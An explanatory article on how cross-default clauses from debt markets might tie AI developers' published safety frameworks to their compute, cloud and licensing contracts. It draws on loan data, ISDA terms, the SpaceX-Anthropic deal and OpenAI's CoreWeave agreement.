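# Cross-default clauses for AI safety commitments in compute, cloud and licensing contracts

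## What a cross-default clause is and what AI developers have promised

A cross-default clause makes a party's default under one contract count as a default under another. Lenders use these clauses widely, so if a borrower misses a payment to one bank, other banks may also be able to demand their money back. In principle, the same kind of clause could impose consequences on an artificial intelligence (AI) developer that breaks its published safety promises.

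In a hypothetical case, a developer has a published policy of testing every new model, before release, for the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. It leases a data centre, buys more computing power from a cloud provider, and licenses its models to a software company for use in that company's products. After a rival announces a release date, the developer ships its new model without running the test, which would have taken two weeks. The lease requires the developer to follow its published policy, so when the landlord learns of the missed test, it sends the developer a notice and waits the thirty days the lease allows for fixing the breach. The developer does nothing, and the landlord may then end the lease. The cloud contract and the licence each contain a cross-default clause tied to the lease, so the cloud provider and the software company may now end their contracts too.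 None of the three companies has to do so, but the developer could lose its hardware and part of its income if they do.

### The vocabulary of default

A default is a failure to do what a contract requires. The developer's promise in the lease is a covenant, a promise to do or not do something while the contract runs. Chen (2021), in *Cross Default*, divides loan covenants into affirmative ones, such as delivering audited accounts on time, and negative ones, such as not letting debt rise too high relative to profits. A promise to run an evaluation would be affirmative, and a promise not to release a model without safeguards would be negative. When a borrower breaks a covenant that does not concern repayment, lenders call it a technical default. A skipped evaluation is closest to a technical default, because the developer has missed no payment and the counterparty (the other party to a contract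 with the developer) has lost nothing it can easily measure.

A default lets the other side end the contract only if it is one of the events the contract lists for this purpose, called events of default. A breach often becomes an event of default only after a cure period, the time allowed to fix it. A borrower that is late with its accounts can easily cure the breach by delivering them. A skipped test is harder to cure, because the public has had access to the model by the time the developer runs the test. The drafter must decide whether a late test is enough or whether the developer must also withdraw the model until it passes. The other side can also grant a waiver, which is a decision not to use its right to end the contract over a given breach.

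Chen illustrates cross-default with a car loan that goes into default because the borrower has defaulted on a mortgage. A cross-acceleration clause is narrower. It takes effect only once the other creditor has accelerated its loan, which means demanding early repayment. If that creditor overlooks the breach, the clause is not triggered. A lease has no loan to accelerate, so the nearest equivalent for an AI developer would let the cloud provider act only after the landlord had terminated the lease.

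Borrowers also bargain for other limits. Chen mentions a minimum debt size (a threshold) and an exclusion for debts that the borrower disputes in good faith. That exclusion would matter far more in a safety clause than in a loan, because a developer can often argue honestly about whether an evaluation was good enough, while a borrower rarely can about whether it paid on time.

The other contract does not have to be a loan. In *Cross-Default Provisions* (2018), Lumempouw describes a lender that finances a car factory and treats a default on the construction contract as a default on the loan, because an unfinished factory earns no money to repay it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to link different kinds of contracts, but the lender has a clear financial reason for the link, while a landlord's rent does not depend as obviously on a biological-weapons test.

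### What developers have published

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does at given risk levels. METR, an organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed in December 2025 and finds nine recurring elements.

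| Element | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds: levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) against theft | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that try to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |
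| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Accountability, through internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |

Under a typical framework, the developer evaluates a model, compares the result with a stated capability threshold, and applies stronger security or safeguards if the model has reached it. If the safeguards are not ready, many frameworks call for a halt.

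In the frameworks of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, the comparison found no commitment on when or how often to evaluate models, so a clause triggered by a missed evaluation would have had little basis in those frameworks. All twelve developers also provided for changing their own text. A clause that mentions "the safety framework" therefore has to identify the version, and sometimes also the document. Anthropic (2026), for example, lists both a Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework on its page about voluntary commitments.

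Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself in its opening line as "our voluntary framework". The word "voluntary" matters legally because a contract ordinarily binds because each side promises or gives something to the other, in terms definite enough for a court to apply. A developer that posts a policy on its website promises nothing to its landlord in particular, gets nothing from the landlord in return, and can still rewrite the policy. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The landlord's right to end the lease comes from the lease and the general law of contract, so if the lease does not mention the framework, breaking the framework will usually not affect the lease.

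There are exceptions. A developer that falsely tells a customer during negotiations that it follows its framework may have made a misrepresentation for which the customer can sue. Legislation can also turn the promise into a duty. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers, meaning the biggest builders of the most capable models, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. As enacted in 2025, the statute lets only the state's attorney general seek civil penalties, so it gives a landlord no direct remedy. It may still help a landlord indirectly, because many commercial contracts contain a covenant to obey applicable law, and a developer that violates the statute by breaking its framework could breach that covenant too.

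Outsiders have sometimes thought the frameworks were firmer than they are. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes Anthropic's earlier policy as committing the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the policy's rewrite replies that Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The essay concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast".

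A contract could partly bind the developer to its framework, because the developer would need the landlord's consent to change a lease. A lease that refers to the framework "as amended from time to time" loses most of this advantage, since the developer can then loosen its covenant on its own by updating a web page.

### Three ways to link the contracts

The term "cross-default for AI safety" could describe several arrangements, which differ in where they put the safety promise and how they fail.

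In true cross-default, contract B is in default because contract A is. The cloud contract in the invented case would read:

> An Event of Default by the Developer under the Data-Centre Lease is an Event of Default under this Agreement.

This follows the pattern of a sample loan clause that accompanies Chen's article, in which a breach of covenant "shall be deemed a Default under each of the Loan Documents". Only the lease has to contain a safety covenant. The cloud provider doesn't have to judge biological-weapons tests, but someone must be obliged to tell it whether the lease is in default. One weakness is that unpaid rent would put the cloud contract in default just as a skipped evaluation would, unless the drafter limits the link to the safety covenant. Another is that enforcement depends on the landlord. If the landlord waives the default, the cloud provider will probably lose its right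 as well, because there is no longer an event of default for its clause to refer to.

With a common trigger, neither contract refers to the other. Both name the same outside event:

> It is an Event of Default if the Developer releases a Covered Model before completing an evaluation that its Safety Framework requires.

That event is the safety trigger, the safety-related event that the clause treats as a default. The landlord's waiver no longer affects the cloud provider, and unpaid rent stays a matter between landlord and tenant. But each counterparty has to discover and prove the missed evaluation separately. Two counterparties could reach different conclusions from the same facts, and both could be right if their contracts are worded slightly differently, for example if only one has "material" before "evaluation".

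A common certificate hands the judgement to someone else. Each contract requires the developer to keep a current document from a third party:

> The Developer shall at all times hold a current certificate from the Assessor that it complies with its Safety Framework.

The assessor here is the determining body, the person or institution whose finding establishes whether the safety trigger has occurred. The landlord and the cloud provider only have to check whether a certificate is in date. This also shifts the burden of proof from the counterparty, which has to show a breach under a common trigger, to the developer, which has to obtain new proof of compliance before its current certificate expires. If the assessor closes, falls behind or quarrels with the developer over fees, every contract could go into default at once even though the developer has kept all its promises.

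Only the clause tied to the lease is strictly a cross-default clause, though a drafter can combine the designs. For instance, the lease might require the certificate, and a default under the lease might also count as a default under the cloud contract.

### Present status and nearest relatives

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal to use cross-default for AI safety commitments, and no public AI contract appears to contain such a clause. Private contracts might. A US company that registers shares for sale to the public need not file a contract made in the ordinary course of business with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless its business substantially depends on that contract. SEC staff asked SpaceX about this rule in connection with its contract to supply computing power to Anthropic, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the research newsletter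 Cape Fear Advisors. The contract was worth about $15 billion a year, and SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion. SpaceX still argued in June for leaving its Anthropic agreements unfiled, the newsletter reports in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). If agreements that large can go unfiled, a smaller contract containing a cross-default clause could too.

The same deal comes closest to a real example. When SpaceX leased its Colossus 1 supercomputer to Anthropic in May 2026, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could take back its computers if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, notes that the press release did not mention this right and that it is unclear whether the contract contains it.

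SpaceX may not have needed a safety right. According to its share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), either party could terminate on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could have taken the computers back for any reason or none. A safety right would have let it do so three months sooner at most. Anthropic's October filing showed longer terms, with no exit notice before January 2027 according to Cape Fear Advisors. A separate safety right would matter more under those terms, but it would apply to one contract and trigger nothing in any other. "Harm humanity" is also a very loose test to leave with the chief executive of a competitor. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, described the worry as "more just about who's running the provision."

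A US government letter to Anthropic has a trigger closer to that of a cross-default clause, but a less similar mechanism. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* describes how the Department of Commerce lifted controls on the company but reserved the right to reimpose them should it "fail to adhere to its commitments". Breaking a commitment can therefore have a consequence outside the commitment itself, but a regulator decides whether to impose it, and the letter doesn't define criteria for that decision.

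*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models an AI race in which players can agree beforehand to act safely in every round. A player who agrees and then acts unsafely may be slowed down, either by the other player, who is slowed down too, or by an outside institution. This resembles cross-default quite closely, because a developer that loses a data centre slows down and a landlord that ends the lease loses rent. As in any such scheme, players who never commit face no sanction for acting unsafely, so a developer could escape a cross-default clause by promising less in its framework.

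The Windfall Clause is an older proposal for a binding promise in which developers would commit in advance to donate a large share of any extremely large profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, identify two obstacles. Firms need a reason to join, and they must believe the commitments are credible. In their model, firms gain from joining under a wide range of scenarios, and join more often when the competition is more dangerous. This gives some hope that developers would accept a binding promise, though it is much easier to check whether a firm has given away profits than whether it has evaluated a model properly.

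*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes enforcing commitments through hardware instead of the courts. Devices would let the owner of AI chips irrevocably commit them to a set of rules for a fixed period, and other parties could verify the commitment. Each party could make its commitment conditional on the others making the same one. Parties could also renew before their commitments expired, so that a failure to renew would warn the others. The hardware would prevent breaches rather than penalise them as a cross-default clause does, but it could enforce only rules that a device can check.

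The existing debate about linked AI contracts focuses on providers in financial distress. *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, a November 2026 article by Claudia Koon Ghee Wee in Internet Policy Review, discusses how lenders, investors and operators outside the service contract may then decide whether a service continues. About half of England's National Health Service trusts have access to AI tools that help radiologists review chest X-rays. A cross-default clause for safety would create another way for such services to lose their computing power, even if the provider were solvent.

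## How cross-default works in debt markets

A cross-default clause usually takes effect only after the borrower has let a cure period run out under another contract. Even then, the borrower and its lenders often renegotiate before anyone demands repayment. An AI developer and its counterparties would also need room to renegotiate, so the procedures for curing a default and renegotiating matter as much as the clause.

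### From breach to bankruptcy

CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) shows the steps in a recent loan. CoreWeave rents out computing power for AI, and in May 2026 a group of lenders agreed to lend one of its subsidiaries up to $3.1 billion, largely for new infrastructure. Breaching certain covenants is an immediate event of default, but if the subsidiary is late with its financial statements, it has thirty days to cure the breach. The thirty days start when a responsible officer learns of the breach or the subsidiary receives notice of it, whichever happens first. A safety clause could use the same rule, since a developer will usually know about a skipped evaluation long before its landlord does.

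Other breaches follow different timetables. Late interest becomes an event of default after three business days. If the subsidiary lacks the cash for a monthly payment, it can cure the shortfall by raising new equity within about a month.

If the accounts still haven't arrived after thirty days, the lenders may cancel any lending they have not yet made, demand immediate repayment of what they have lent, and enforce their rights over the collateral. An agent takes these steps for the lenders once enough of them ask it to. The whole loan falls due automatically only in a bankruptcy. Meanwhile, the borrower's other creditors check whether their own cross-default clauses now apply. If so, they gain the rights listed in their contracts.

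Often the lender agrees to a waiver. CoreWeave broke several terms of an earlier $7.6 billion loan in 2024 and asked its biggest lender, Blackstone, to amend the terms and waive the defaults, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TipRanks. CoreWeave was still able to borrow on a large scale afterward. Changing a loan is routine. A draft of *Default Clauses in Debt Contracts* (Li, Lou and Vasvari, 2012) cites Roberts and Sufi's finding that borrowers and lenders renegotiate over 90% of long-term loans before they mature, and a study by Dou that puts the share at 76% of loans. Many of these renegotiations have nothing to do with a default, but they get both sides used to reopening their contract.

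If talks fail, the lender may accelerate the loan, making the full balance due immediately. Few firms can repay years of borrowing at once. Schwarcz (2025), in *Secondary-Default Remedies*, explains that firms that can't repay normally file for bankruptcy, which suspends creditors' enforcement and prevents a race to seize assets. A firm that relies on new credit can collapse even sooner, if the lender stops lending. Bankruptcy can also give a firm time to appeal a court judgment, as it did for Texaco. Li, Lou and Vasvari (2015), in *Default clauses in debt contracts*, describe how Texaco filed after an $11 billion judgment against it threatened to contribute to a breach of its debt agreements.

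Creditors have good reason to settle before that point. About three quarters of defaulting firms restructure their debts out of court, according to research that Li and colleagues cite. Lenders recover about eighty cents on the dollar in those exchanges, compared with fifty-one cents in a court-supervised reorganisation. The gap probably exists partly because the firms that end up in court were in worse shape to begin with.

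### The parts of a standard clause

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) publishes the standard contract for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The cross-default clause in ISDA's contract differs from CoreWeave's in ways that are easy to miss.

A drafter first has to decide which debts to include. CoreWeave's clause covers "Material Indebtedness", while the ISDA form covers borrowed money that a party, its guarantor or a named affiliate owes to anyone. The parties can widen the ISDA definition to include leases, other derivatives or any obligation to pay money, according to ISDA training slides (2025). The law professor Christian Johnson reports in GlobalCapital's *Liquidity & The ISDA Master Agreement* that some derivatives dealers try to include any contractual obligation. He warns that a wide definition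 includes contracts prone to technical defaults, which the parties would normally cure or waive, and gives an aggressive dealer an excuse to terminate. A clause covering safety evaluations would be wider still, because a duty to test a model isn't a duty to pay anyone.

The threshold mostly measures the size of the other debt, not the seriousness of the breach. Under the ISDA form, missed payments count only if they add up to the threshold. For any other kind of default, the debt itself has to reach the threshold. A firm that delivers its accounts late under a $500 million loan therefore meets a $20 million threshold, even if the delay has caused no loss. A safety clause that copied this design would exclude small contracts but still count minor breaches of large ones, so its drafter would need a separate test of how serious the breach was.

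The parties can also express the threshold in several ways under ISDA's terms, including as a fixed sum, a percentage of shareholders' equity, or the lower of the two. Johnson writes that dealers ask for 2–3% of equity when the clause applies to them, but for between zero and $20 million when it applies to a small customer. Johnson advises customers to keep the threshold at least as high as in their other contracts, because otherwise a small missed payment could trigger cross-default under the derivatives contract first, and then under the loans as a result.

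CoreWeave's clause applies whatever cure period the other debt allows. The ISDA form does much the same for missed payments. Some bonds add more time. For example, a sample clause in the appendix to Li and colleagues' study gives the company ten days after notice.

The exclusions remove events that look like defaults but don't suggest that the borrower is in trouble. CoreWeave's clause excludes debt that falls due because the borrower sold the asset securing it, if the contracts permitted the sale. It also excludes customary early repayments, such as those that follow a fire or a change of control, and the ordinary termination of swaps. ISDA offers optional wording that excludes administrative errors, such as a clerk's mistake with a bank transfer, and cases where the party disputes the other creditor's claim in good faith.

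The most important words in a cross-default clause determine whether the other creditor must have demanded early repayment or only have the right to. The ISDA clause, which Law Insider's *Common use of Cross-Default Clause in Contracts* reproduces, applies to debt "becoming, or becoming capable at such time of being declared, due and payable", so an unused right to demand repayment is enough. CoreWeave's clause requires a default whose effect "is to cause" the other debt to fall due early, with notice where the other contract requires it. Many loan agreements add "or permit" after "cause", and without those words CoreWeave's clause is close to cross-acceleration. A summary of the loan's terms on Boardroom Alpha still lists "cross-defaults with certain other indebtedness", so a clause's label doesn't reliably show what triggers it.

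### Late accounts at an invented company

A manufacturer owes a group of banks $500 million and bondholders $300 million. Its auditors find a problem at a foreign subsidiary, so the firm misses the bank loan's deadline for audited accounts. The loan has no cure period for this breach, so it is immediately an event of default. The firm has never missed a payment, and after 20 days the banks accept its explanation and waive the default.

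Whether the bondholders can act in the meantime depends on their clause. Both versions below have their own ten-day cure period, and for simplicity the firm receives notice on the first day.

| Day | The loan | Bond with cross-default | Bond with cross-acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accounts are overdue and the banks may demand $500m | Ten-day cure period starts | No effect |
| 10 | The banks are still talking to the firm | Bondholders may demand $300m | No effect |
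| 20 | The banks waive the default | Bondholders probably lose the right if they have not used it | No effect |

With cross-default, the bondholders have ten days in which they can demand $300 million because the firm's accounts are late. If they do so on day 15, the banks' waiver on day 20 probably won't undo the demand. The waiver may not protect the loan either. If the loan has its own cross-default clause, the bondholders' demand triggers a second event of default, which the banks' waiver of the late accounts doesn't cover. The firm could then owe the full $800 million at once. To be safe, it has to negotiate with the bondholders as well as the banks, and the bondholders can ask for something in return.

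With cross-acceleration, the bondholders cannot demand repayment, because the banks never demanded theirs. If the banks had demanded the $500 million on day 20, the bondholders could have demanded their own repayment ten days later, unless the banks had withdrawn their demand by then.

A longer cure period in the loan would also have protected the firm. If the loan had allowed thirty days, as CoreWeave's does, the banks could not yet have accelerated it when they granted the waiver on day 20. The ISDA wording would not have applied, because nobody could yet have declared the loan due. Only a clause triggered by any "default", even one that had not become an event of default, would have applied.

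The bond probably has its own covenant to deliver accounts, and bonds typically give a company sixty days or more to cure such a breach. The cross-default clause lets the bondholders act on day ten instead, as if they had the banks' stricter terms, so the longer cure period that the firm negotiated in the bond protects it much less. An AI developer could face the same problem if its cloud provider allowed a long cure period and its landlord a short one, because a cross-default clause in the cloud contract would let the provider act as soon as the landlord could.

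### Why lenders want it

ISDA's rationale for its cross-default clause is that a borrower that has defaulted on one creditor is more likely to default on another. Without the clause, a creditor might have to wait for its own missed payment while the borrower used its remaining cash to pay others.

The clause also gives a creditor a place in the negotiations. Suppose a struggling firm offers its bank extra collateral in return for not accelerating the loan. A derivatives dealer with a cross-default clause can ask for collateral at the same time. A dealer with only cross-acceleration has nothing to bargain with, because its clause is triggered only if the bank accelerates, which the bank has agreed not to do. Dealers generally resist cross-acceleration for this reason, according to GlobalCapital.

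Competition of this kind also helps explain why late accounts can end a loan. Schwarcz calls a technical default like this a "secondary default". Covenants about accounts or property taxes started as an early-warning system. If a borrower broke one, the lender could typically charge a higher rate, known as default interest, to make up for the added risk. Both sides apparently wanted to avoid acceleration.

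As unsecured lending spread, lenders wanted more options. Schwarcz compares Lender A, which can treat a secondary default as an event of default, with Lender B, which can only charge default interest. Lender A can ask for collateral in exchange for a waiver, and would then have priority over Lender B for repayment. Lender B therefore has a reason to insist on the same right in its next loan. Schwarcz likens this to a race to the bottom. Lenders can now threaten a firm's survival over breaches that once cost it some extra interest, although courts have sometimes refused to let them.

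Lenders adopted these clauses partly to avoid being last in line for repayment, so the clauses' popularity is weak evidence that they are well designed. A cloud provider may have little reason to want a matching right, because a landlord who ends a developer's lease over a skipped evaluation doesn't gain a claim on money the provider was counting on. The older remedy of a higher price might suit both the provider and the developer better.

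### Evidence from 14,000 contracts

The best evidence on how lenders write these clauses comes from Li and colleagues, who read the default sections of 4,627 bond prospectuses and 9,361 syndicated loans (loans made by groups of lenders). The borrowers were non-financial public companies in the United States, and the contracts dated from 1996 to 2009. Every contract listed bankruptcy, missed payments of principal or interest, and breach of covenant as events of default. Nearly all of the loans also included cross-default, but only about half of the bonds did.

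| | Loans | Bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with a cross-default or cross-acceleration clause | 95% | 52% |
| Usual form of the clause | Cross-default | Cross-acceleration |
| Average cure period in that clause | 1 day | 17 days |
| Average cure period for a breach of covenant | 6 days | 71 days |
| Average threshold, as a share of the borrower's assets | 0.78% | 0.60% |
| Average strictness score for all default clauses | 16.6 | 10.3 |

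At least half of the loans allowed no time to cure a breach of covenant. However, bonds had slightly stricter thresholds than loans as a share of assets. Bond issuers tend to be much larger firms, so their thresholds in dollars may well be higher.

The strictness score adds up the scores of individual clauses. A contract without a cross-default clause gets 0 for it. If the clause is present, its score is

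> 1 + ½ × (C_max − C) / (C_max − C_min) + ½ × (T_max − T) / (T_max − T_min)

where C is the cure period, T is the threshold, and the maximum and minimum values come from the whole sample. A clause with the shortest cure period and the lowest threshold gets 2, and one with the longest and highest gets 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this method is potentially arbitrary. It gives the cure period and the threshold equal weight, for example, though a borrower might care far more about one of them.

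In 522 cases where the same firm issued both bonds and loans in the same year, the bonds had the looser terms 97% of the time, so the gap does not seem to arise because different firms use each market. It does not seem to depend on the method either. Li and colleagues argue that bondholders accept looser terms because a default costs them more. There may be thousands of them, they trade their bonds constantly, and each has little reason to spend time on a rescue that would benefit all the others. Some are hedge funds that would gain from a bankruptcy. Banks also usually get paid first. In one study they cite, creditors recovered 82% on syndicated loans but only about 40% on subordinated bonds from the same borrowers.

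Bondholders were also more lenient towards firms with many intangible assets, measured as goodwill plus past spending on research and advertising. Such assets are often worth much less to a buyer than to the firm that built them, so a forced sale recovers little. The effect was modest, with a bond's strictness score falling by 14% of a standard deviation when intangible assets rose by one standard deviation. The link was clear among issuers with the most bank debt relative to the size of the bond, and it disappeared among those with the least. The link was less than half as strong in loans, probably because banks can renegotiate easily and often hold the physical assets as collateral.

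An AI developer is an extreme case of such a firm because much of its value lies in its models, research and staff. Among the bond issuers, intangible assets by this measure averaged only 16% of total assets. The contracts are also at least seventeen years old, so they don't establish how anyone would write a clause for a frontier AI company today. But if bondholders loosen their terms to avoid destroying value they can't recover, counterparties that depend on a developer's survival might want a safety clause that is hard to trigger. A compute provider that could quickly lease the same chips to another customer would risk less by having a strict clause.

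### What makes the clause work

Cross-default suits debt because four conditions usually hold, and a safety commitment doesn't meet them equally well.

The first is an observable trigger. A bank knows whether it has received a payment or a set of accounts, and other creditors can easily establish whether the bank has demanded early repayment. Covenants about profits or debt levels are easier to dispute, but the figures usually come from audited accounts. A landlord could observe some safety breaches about as easily, such as a failure to publish a promised report by a fixed date, but would find it much harder to tell whether an evaluation had revealed everything a model could do.

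The default must also harm all the creditors, or at least be a sign that they may be harmed. Lenders to the same firm depend on the same cash and assets, so if it can't pay one of them, the others have reason to worry. A firm that delivers its accounts late may be hiding a loss that would hurt all its lenders, though lateness is weaker evidence of trouble than a missed payment. If an AI developer skipped a biological-weapons test, its counterparties would be hurt mainly if the release led to a lawsuit, a regulator's order or a loss of customers. Most of the danger would fall on people who have no contract with the developer.

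Acceleration works as a remedy because it lets lenders demand the money they are worried about losing, even if they may not recover all of it. A landlord that ends a developer's lease over a safety breach gets back a data centre, but this would not by itself withdraw the untested model. The landlord's decision may also have more to do with rents than with safety. If rents have risen since the developer signed, the landlord may use a minor breach as an excuse to find a new tenant, and if they have fallen, it may overlook a serious one.

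Finally, renegotiation has to be easy, because a strict clause will sometimes put into default a firm that nobody wants to ruin. Banks can accept very short cure periods because a few of them can meet, study the borrower's private figures and grant a waiver. Bondholders find this much harder, so they give borrowers more time at the outset. A developer could probably bring one landlord and one cloud provider together within days, but not thousands of customers with the clause in their licences. Even the landlord and cloud provider might struggle to agree. Banks in a syndicate argue mostly about money, which they all understand, but these two would have to decide whether a missed evaluation was dangerous, and they may not employ anyone who can judge that.

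## Which AI contracts could be linked and what they say now

Before linking a developer's contracts, a drafter needs to list them, with how long each one lasts and who can end it early. Developers keep most of these terms secret, but some have become public as AI companies sell shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before offering shares to the American public, came with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists among them financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, and a chip lease. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, under which OpenAI has rented servers since May 2025, is also public, though CoreWeave blacked out many of the sums and time limits.

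| Contract | Who supplies whom | Term and early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated compute | SpaceX supplies Anthropic | Runs into 2029, but either side may leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Reserved cloud servers | CoreWeave supplies OpenAI | Runs until the last order expires; either side may leave if the other becomes insolvent or fails to cure a material breach |
| Model sales to businesses | Anthropic supplies its customers | Many customers may leave with little or no notice |
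| Chip rent on credit | Broadcom lends to Anthropic | New borrowing costs 13% instead of 9% during a "Breach Period" |
| Loans to compute providers | Banks and funds lend to companies such as CoreWeave | Lenders may demand early repayment after an event of default |

### Anthropic's lease from SpaceX

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is unusually well documented because both companies have described it to investors. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX's final prospectus in June described a bigger deal, for about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and its successor. Cape Fear Advisors compared the companies' filings and showed that they had changed the terms again by October.

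| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total over the full term | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of the full term | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |
| Earliest notice to leave | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

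SpaceX wanted the short commitment. Musk wrote that the company might need the computers back "if compute gets super tight" and promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Cape Fear Advisors reports that SpaceX's contract to supply Google also has a 90-day exit, so SpaceX seems to prefer selling computing power on short commitments.

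SpaceX's lawyers told the SEC in June that the company could easily find other customers for the capacity. Ending the contract would cost SpaceX more now. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, brought in 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, up from 19.5% in the second.

Musk has also said that SpaceX could take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. In the same posts, which Willison reproduces, he wrote that SpaceX would supply AI companies that were "taking the right steps" to make AI good for humanity. Euronews (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed whether the contract includes this right to take the computers back. Anthropic's October exhibits don't settle the question, because none of those Rijo lists is an agreement with SpaceX.

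If the right exists, it depends on what the AI does, not on whether the company followed its safety framework. Anthropic could skip a required test and keep the computers as long as no harm followed, or lose them after a harmful incident even if it had kept every commitment it had published.

Given these dates, a proper safety covenant would add little to the agreements. Suppose each contained one with a thirty-day cure period. If Anthropic broke the covenants on 1 December 2026 and SpaceX gave notice that day, SpaceX could end both agreements on 31 December, about three months before the earliest ordinary exit from one and five months before the earliest from the other. If the breach came on 1 June 2027, SpaceX could leave on 1 July under the covenants or on 30 August by giving ordinary notice. The covenants would let it leave two months earlier, and Anthropic would otherwise have used about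 $6 billion of computing power in that time. Those two months could matter if the danger lay in a model that Anthropic was still training. They would matter less if Anthropic had already released the model, because it could probably run it on someone else's computers.

### OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave

Cloud agreements normally include an acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers must not do with the service. Standard terms usually let the provider suspend or close the account of a customer who breaks these rules. A drafter might therefore be able to add a safety commitment to the policy and rely on those remedies.

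OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave shows that a large developer can bargain those remedies away. By September 2025 the two companies had signed deals worth up to $22.4 billion (CoreWeave, 2025). Their agreement includes an acceptable-use policy, but CoreWeave has no right to terminate if OpenAI breaks it or uses the servers unlawfully. CoreWeave's "sole remedy" is an indemnity, which requires OpenAI to cover the cost of claims that others bring against CoreWeave. The contract's cap on damages doesn't apply to this indemnity, so OpenAI could owe a great deal after a disaster, but it would owe nothing for a skipped evaluation that led to no lawsuit.

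CoreWeave can't easily suspend the service either. The contract allows this in only a few situations:

- a court or law-enforcement order expressly requires it
- a regulator with authority over CoreWeave demands it
- the two companies have agreed on an outage, for example for maintenance
- an event outside CoreWeave's control, such as a natural disaster, prevents it from providing the service
- OpenAI has not paid a bill that it doesn't dispute
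- OpenAI itself asks for a suspension under the security rules

A regulator with power over OpenAI but not CoreWeave would need an order that expressly required CoreWeave to act. Even then, CoreWeave would have to cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests for help in challenging the order.

Either company can terminate if the other becomes insolvent, or commits a material breach and fails to cure it in time. The cure period is longer for a party making its best efforts to fix the problem. The legible parts of the contract contain no right to terminate without cause. A cross-default clause would therefore give CoreWeave a right it apparently lacks, whereas SpaceX would only gain a faster version of a right it already has.

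A new safety clause in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI should state that it overrides the contract's limit on remedies for unlawful use. OpenAI promises in the contract to obey all applicable laws, and Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. CoreWeave could therefore argue that it can already terminate if OpenAI breaks its framework. But OpenAI could reply that it had used the service unlawfully, and that the contract limits CoreWeave to the indemnity for unlawful use "notwithstanding anything set forth in this Agreement to the contrary". OpenAI could use the same argument against a new clause that didn't override the limit. The drafter could put the clause in an order form, the document that specifies the servers and their price, since an order form prevails over the main agreement when they conflict.

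CoreWeave would also struggle to discover a breach. It is not allowed to look at the data OpenAI stores or processes on the servers unless the law requires it, and it may collect usage statistics only to monitor how well the service is working. However, OpenAI must warn CoreWeave if it expects to run out of money to pay its bills within the next four months. A drafter could adapt this provision to require a warning when the developer expects to miss an evaluation.

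If CoreWeave learned of a breach, it might not be allowed to tell anyone, because the contract's terms and even its existence are confidential. CoreWeave may tell the lenders who finance the service that OpenAI is its customer, but the contract has no similar exception for OpenAI's other suppliers. A cross-default clause in a Microsoft contract, for example, would be hard to use if Microsoft could not find out that OpenAI had defaulted on its contract with CoreWeave. Each linked contract therefore needs a provision that lets the parties report defaults to the other counterparties or, better, requires the developer to report them.

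After termination, CoreWeave must keep serving OpenAI for a minimum period, which only OpenAI can shorten. This protects the many people who use OpenAI's products, but it would also let the developer continue whatever made its supplier want to leave. A safety clause could let the developer keep running its older models for customers during this period, but not train new ones or run the model it failed to test.

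### Selling models to businesses and cloud platforms

In a licence the developer is the supplier, so it loses revenue when a customer leaves. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of their contracts let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Under such a contract, a customer worried about a skipped evaluation can stop buying without a cross-default clause.

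Anthropic has been trying to move these customers onto longer contracts that they can't cancel, in which they agree to spend a minimum amount over several years in return for a discount. A safety clause would have some value to these customers because it could release them from the minimum payment if Anthropic broke its framework. Some would welcome that release for reasons unrelated to safety, especially if a rival had started selling a cheaper model.

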